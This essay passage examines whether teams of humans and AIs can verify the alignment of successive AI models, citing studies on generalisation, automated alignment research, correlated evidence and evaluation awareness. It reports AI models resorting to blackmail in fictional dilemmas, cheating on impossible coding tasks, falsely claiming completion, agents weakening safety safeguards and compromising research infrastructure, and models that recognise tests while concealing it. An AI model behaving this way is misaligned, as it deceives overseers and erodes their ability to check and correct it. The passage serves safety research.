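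Armstrong's worry raises the separate question of whether good behaviour carries over to situations an AI hasn't met. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples brought it to about 1%.

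The researchers also tried a less direct method, training the model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader safety assessment. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

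These gains persisted when Kutasov and colleagues put a smaller model through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good responses. That is encouraging for an invariant, but the test was easy because the later stage also rewarded harmless behaviour. A new round of development might reward speed or profit instead. The researchers also said they don't know how well the methods will work on more capable models, where the inductive step has to hold.

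Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less hopeful view from the same company. *Interpretability team priorities update* reports that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that some kinds of training barely generalised. Together they suggest that a team can sometimes teach a property that extends beyond the training examples, but can't assume it has.

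If alignment doesn't reliably carry over, a team can try to restore it each time. *ReSI* (2026) assumes that safety established for one version of a model may not hold for the next, so it uses an automated search to try to make each version safer. The version with the largest gain in safety goes on to the next round if it still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. The search procedure and the tests stay the same throughout, which guards against the gradual drop in standards that soft invariants can allow. In Dai's model, however, the team doing the searching and testing also changes every round.

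AIs can already do some of this repair work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to build automated researchers, which looked for ways to reduce ten known faults in other models, including deception and flattery. The automated researchers' best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they were developed on, which matters if successor models keep getting larger. But all ten faults had public tests for checking whether a repair had worked, and a team can't check its repairs this way when nobody has learned to measure the drift.

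## Can a team of humans and AIs tell whether its next AI is safe?

The commenter who expected a team's invariants to drift also objected that, in Dai's model, people who don't know how to make an AI safe hand the problem to a future team and trust that team to handle it. The commenter called this a "known antipattern" in thinking about AI.

When Dai asked for an explanation, the commenter replied that the team is a kind of self-improving AI, and "a pretty opaque one". People can only explain a particular decision it makes by arguing that sensible researchers wouldn't do anything so stupid, and that reasoning is prone to wishful thinking. The commenter would rather launch an AI for which at least some decisions can be explained in another way. The tiling agents would qualify, since each of their actions comes with a proof. But the commenter conceded that a more direct solution to alignment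 might not exist.

Airline passengers rely on crews whose decisions they can't explain, because millions of earlier flights landed safely. Dai's team can't build up that kind of record, because its newest member is always more capable than any it has had before. Delegating the problem to a later team is still reasonable if that team is better placed to solve it and someone can check its answer, though the second condition is harder to meet.

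### Plans to hand over alignment research

In August 2022 OpenAI outlined its approach to alignment, which ended with training AIs to do alignment research. OpenAI expected these AIs to help make their successors more aligned, while human researchers spent more time reviewing the AIs' work. The plan relied on the belief that evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it.

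In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer adopted the commenter's phrase as a goal. Clymer proposed that safety researchers should aim mainly to replace themselves with AI agents, and leave the more ambitious goal of aligning far more capable systems to those agents. The world might still be in danger afterwards, but human technical researchers would have dealt with most of the risks they could address. This makes passing the buck easier to defend, because people would have to judge only the AIs that replace them. The safety of later systems would depend on how well those AIs judge their successors.

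Part of the handover has begun. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and notes that such a system could also research alignment. It says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach aligned, full recursive self-improvement. For now, people still set the priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system.

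OpenAI published further measurements in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of their assigned two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, where task length is the time a person would need. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, which could account for some of the increase.

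These are mostly not the skills a safety assessment needs. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents did best at watching training runs for problems, with 79% success, but that OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents' research judgement. Agents can also damage the checks themselves. OpenAI reported in October that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

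Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. One of the report's arguments against severe hidden misalignment relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models. That experience is sensible evidence, but it has the same weakness as the cyclist's safe record at lower speeds, and the report lists sudden changes with scale among its limitations.

### How a team can be wrong without sabotage

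The most detailed criticism of such plans is *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. The paper describes a process with almost the same structure as Dai's. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on aligning Agent N+1. They then produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, Agent N+1 is deployed and helps assess Agent N+2.

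The first assessment must therefore also estimate whether people will be able to judge Agent N+1's research well enough to assess Agent N+2, as Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote. Without that estimate, the team could approve a harmless new member and still lose its ability to approve the next one. Christiano's stronger definition of alignment includes a similar requirement.

The process could fail because Agent 0 is already scheming and sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next agent, though the team would then know to stop. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and assume that the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. They argue that the team could still produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

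The argument starts from the difference between crisp tasks, which have a clear test of success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't. Proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment are crisp tasks. On fuzzy tasks, reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people are good at recognising a picture of a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Supervision is harder when a task is fuzzy and human judgement about it is also systematically flawed.

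A team can't test a possibly dangerous AI by putting it in charge of something important and waiting to see what happens. The team has to use substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned. Somebody must then judge how much the results reveal about the real system. Researchers who work on making AI more capable have an easier time, because they can train a model, measure its score and try again.

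Even research with clear right and wrong answers takes work to check. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, the day after releasing them, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. That error was indisputable once someone found it, but a mistaken judgement about whether an honesty test is relevant may never become so obvious.

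Human researchers make such misjudgements too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists gave up the idea only after decades of work and some decisive experiments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research done by AIs will contain errors that are harder to find. Training agents on human approval removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents may also make mistakes no human would think to look for, and produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, some arguments may be too difficult for any person to follow.

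Current models already cheat on hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People caught these cases because the tasks were designed to be impossible, but they don't know the answer to a safety question in advance.

The paper uses examples to support an argument about what could happen, but it doesn't measure how often such errors survive review. Its claim that alignment lacks safe feedback also seems a little too strong, because people can learn a good deal from a visible failure that they survive. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training, brought it back with more restrictions, and later paused some training for two weeks. The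 paper's argument applies fully to failures that stay hidden or are too large to recover from.

### Ten papers and one assumption

A team can also reach the wrong conclusion from research that contains no mistakes. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, Agent N writes ten papers, each giving some evidence that Agent N+1 isn't scheming. Together they look convincing, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models come to behave as they do, and nobody has noticed that an error in that theory would undermine them all.

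The paper gives no figures, so the following ones are invented. Suppose the team starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each paper reports a reassuring result that is twice as likely for a safe agent as for a scheming one. If the papers are independent, the evidence multiplies:

- Before the papers, the odds are 4 to 1 that the agent is safe.
- Ten papers multiply these odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.
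- The final odds are 4,096 to 1, which puts the chance of scheming at about 0.02%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would produce the same reassuring results as a safe one. The ten papers then shift the odds toward safety by a factor of only about 10, so the chance of scheming is about 2.5%, roughly a hundred times what the team believes.

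More papers of the same kind would hardly help. Even a thousand of them would leave the chance of scheming at about 2.4%, because none would be any use if the theory were false. Testing the theory itself would help far more. If tests could reduce the team's doubt about it from 10% to 1%, the original ten papers would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.3%.

In practice, the team may not know which assumptions its papers share. Copies of one agent tend to have the same blind spots because they have the same training, and human reviewers share biases too. The connections between papers can also change suddenly. For example, several results might depend on the next agent being unable to interfere with its own training, and they would all fail once an agent learned to do so. The team could ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, which would be easier to combine, but it would then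 have to trust the agent's choice.

### When the AI suspects a test

Tests of an AI's behaviour rely on the assumption that the AI behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave AI models the role of a research assistant inside an AI company and looked for signs that they would sabotage safety research. That role is close to the one AIs have in Dai's model. The researchers also examined whether the models could tell the scenario from real use.

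Recent models often consider whether they are being evaluated. In December 2026, UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation.

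A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. Anthropic has used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for cases where awareness of a test affected what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might play along with a scenario it considers fictional.

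A model may recognize that it is being tested without saying so in what it writes. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by UK AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified fewer evaluations but disclosed its awareness more often, in 11% of interactions.

Another invented example shows how much evidence a team could lose if a misaligned AI can tell when it is being tested. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI is misaligned, and that a misaligned AI would misbehave in half of all tests if it suspected nothing. It would then have about one chance in a million of passing 20 tests, so a perfect record would be strong evidence that the AI was aligned. But if a misaligned AI suspected 96% of the tests and behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only 2% of tests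 and would pass all 20 about two times in three. A perfect record would then lower the chance of misalignment only from 10% to about 7%.

The example assumes that the AI can tell tests from real work. If it were equally suspicious in real use, it would be equally restrained there, and the tests would be a fair sample of its behaviour. The worst case is an AI that suspects it is being tested during nearly every test but hardly ever during real tasks. Agents that write the tests might contribute to this problem. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the file's purpose to the model.

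Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. That would solve the problem, but a team couldn't confirm that an AI does this just by giving it more tests of the same kind. The team would need evidence from real use or from inside the model.

### The case for optimism

People who favour these plans expect Agent N to assess only Agent N+1, not a superintelligence. They hope that the gap in ability between one agent and the next will stay small enough for Agent N to do the extra research needed to align Agent N+1. An optimist can therefore argue by induction from today's models, which mostly do what people want and which people can still check fairly well.

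The gap between one model and the next may not stay small without effort. The Rundown AI reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, probably in large part because of help from AI. If a company spent as long as before on each round, the gap would nearly double. To keep it the same size, the company's team would have to finish each assessment in about half the time.

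In an experiment published in 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong model on answers from a much weaker one, mistakes included, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The strong model did better than its supervisor because it didn't simply copy the mistakes. The researchers measured how much of the gap it closed between the supervisor's score and the score it would get after training on correct answers. If those scores are 60% and 90%, for example, a strong model that scores 80% has closed two thirds of the gap.

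With the researchers' best method, GPT-4 recovered most of the gap on standard language tasks when supervised by a model at about GPT-2's level. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to the judgements alignment requires. The results are encouraging evidence that weak supervision can bring out abilities a strong model already has. They don't show that a weak supervisor can recognise a strong model with bad aims. The researchers could also calculate the scores only because they knew the correct answers.

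AI labour could also make checking much more thorough. By October, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If the company spent a tenth of that time on evaluation, 100 researchers would have the equivalent of 57 extra evaluators each day. How much they would help depends on whether they make different mistakes. If one reviewer misses 30% of errors, five independent reviewers would all miss about 0.2% of them, but five that make the same mistakes would still miss 30%.

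Clymer suggested that developers could deliberately create a varied group of AI reviewers, such as simulated versions of Eliezer Yudkowsky, which would probably go wrong in slightly different ways. The AIs could then use lie detection or ordinary tests to find and fix one another's faults. Clymer wasn't sure that this would work. His suggestion answers part of the argument about correlated evidence, but AIs with different personalities may still share training data and a base model.

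Clymer also considered whether the AIs might only be pretending to be aligned. An AI might plan to do six-month tasks safely and then defect when asked to create its successor. Clymer thought that developers might be able to detect such a plan, and that this was at least more tractable than making AIs reliable in situations very different from their training. However, detecting plans would not catch an AI's honest misjudgements, because they involve no plan to defect.

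Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, was more doubtful about handing the problem over to AI. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) presents six theses, deliberately without hedges. The first two are that AI safety won't be solved on its own and that an "AI scientist" won't solve it either. Clymer could accept the first, since his plan needs a lot of human work before the handover. The second directly challenges any plan in which people stop once they have built a good enough AI researcher.

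Experiments could settle some of this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts an AI's help with questions that experts can already answer, or with finished research projects too recent for the AI to have seen. They also propose having one group use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, which a second group would try to find with AI help. Each experiment would measure how well a team can check work beyond its own ability, but only where someone else already knows the right answer.
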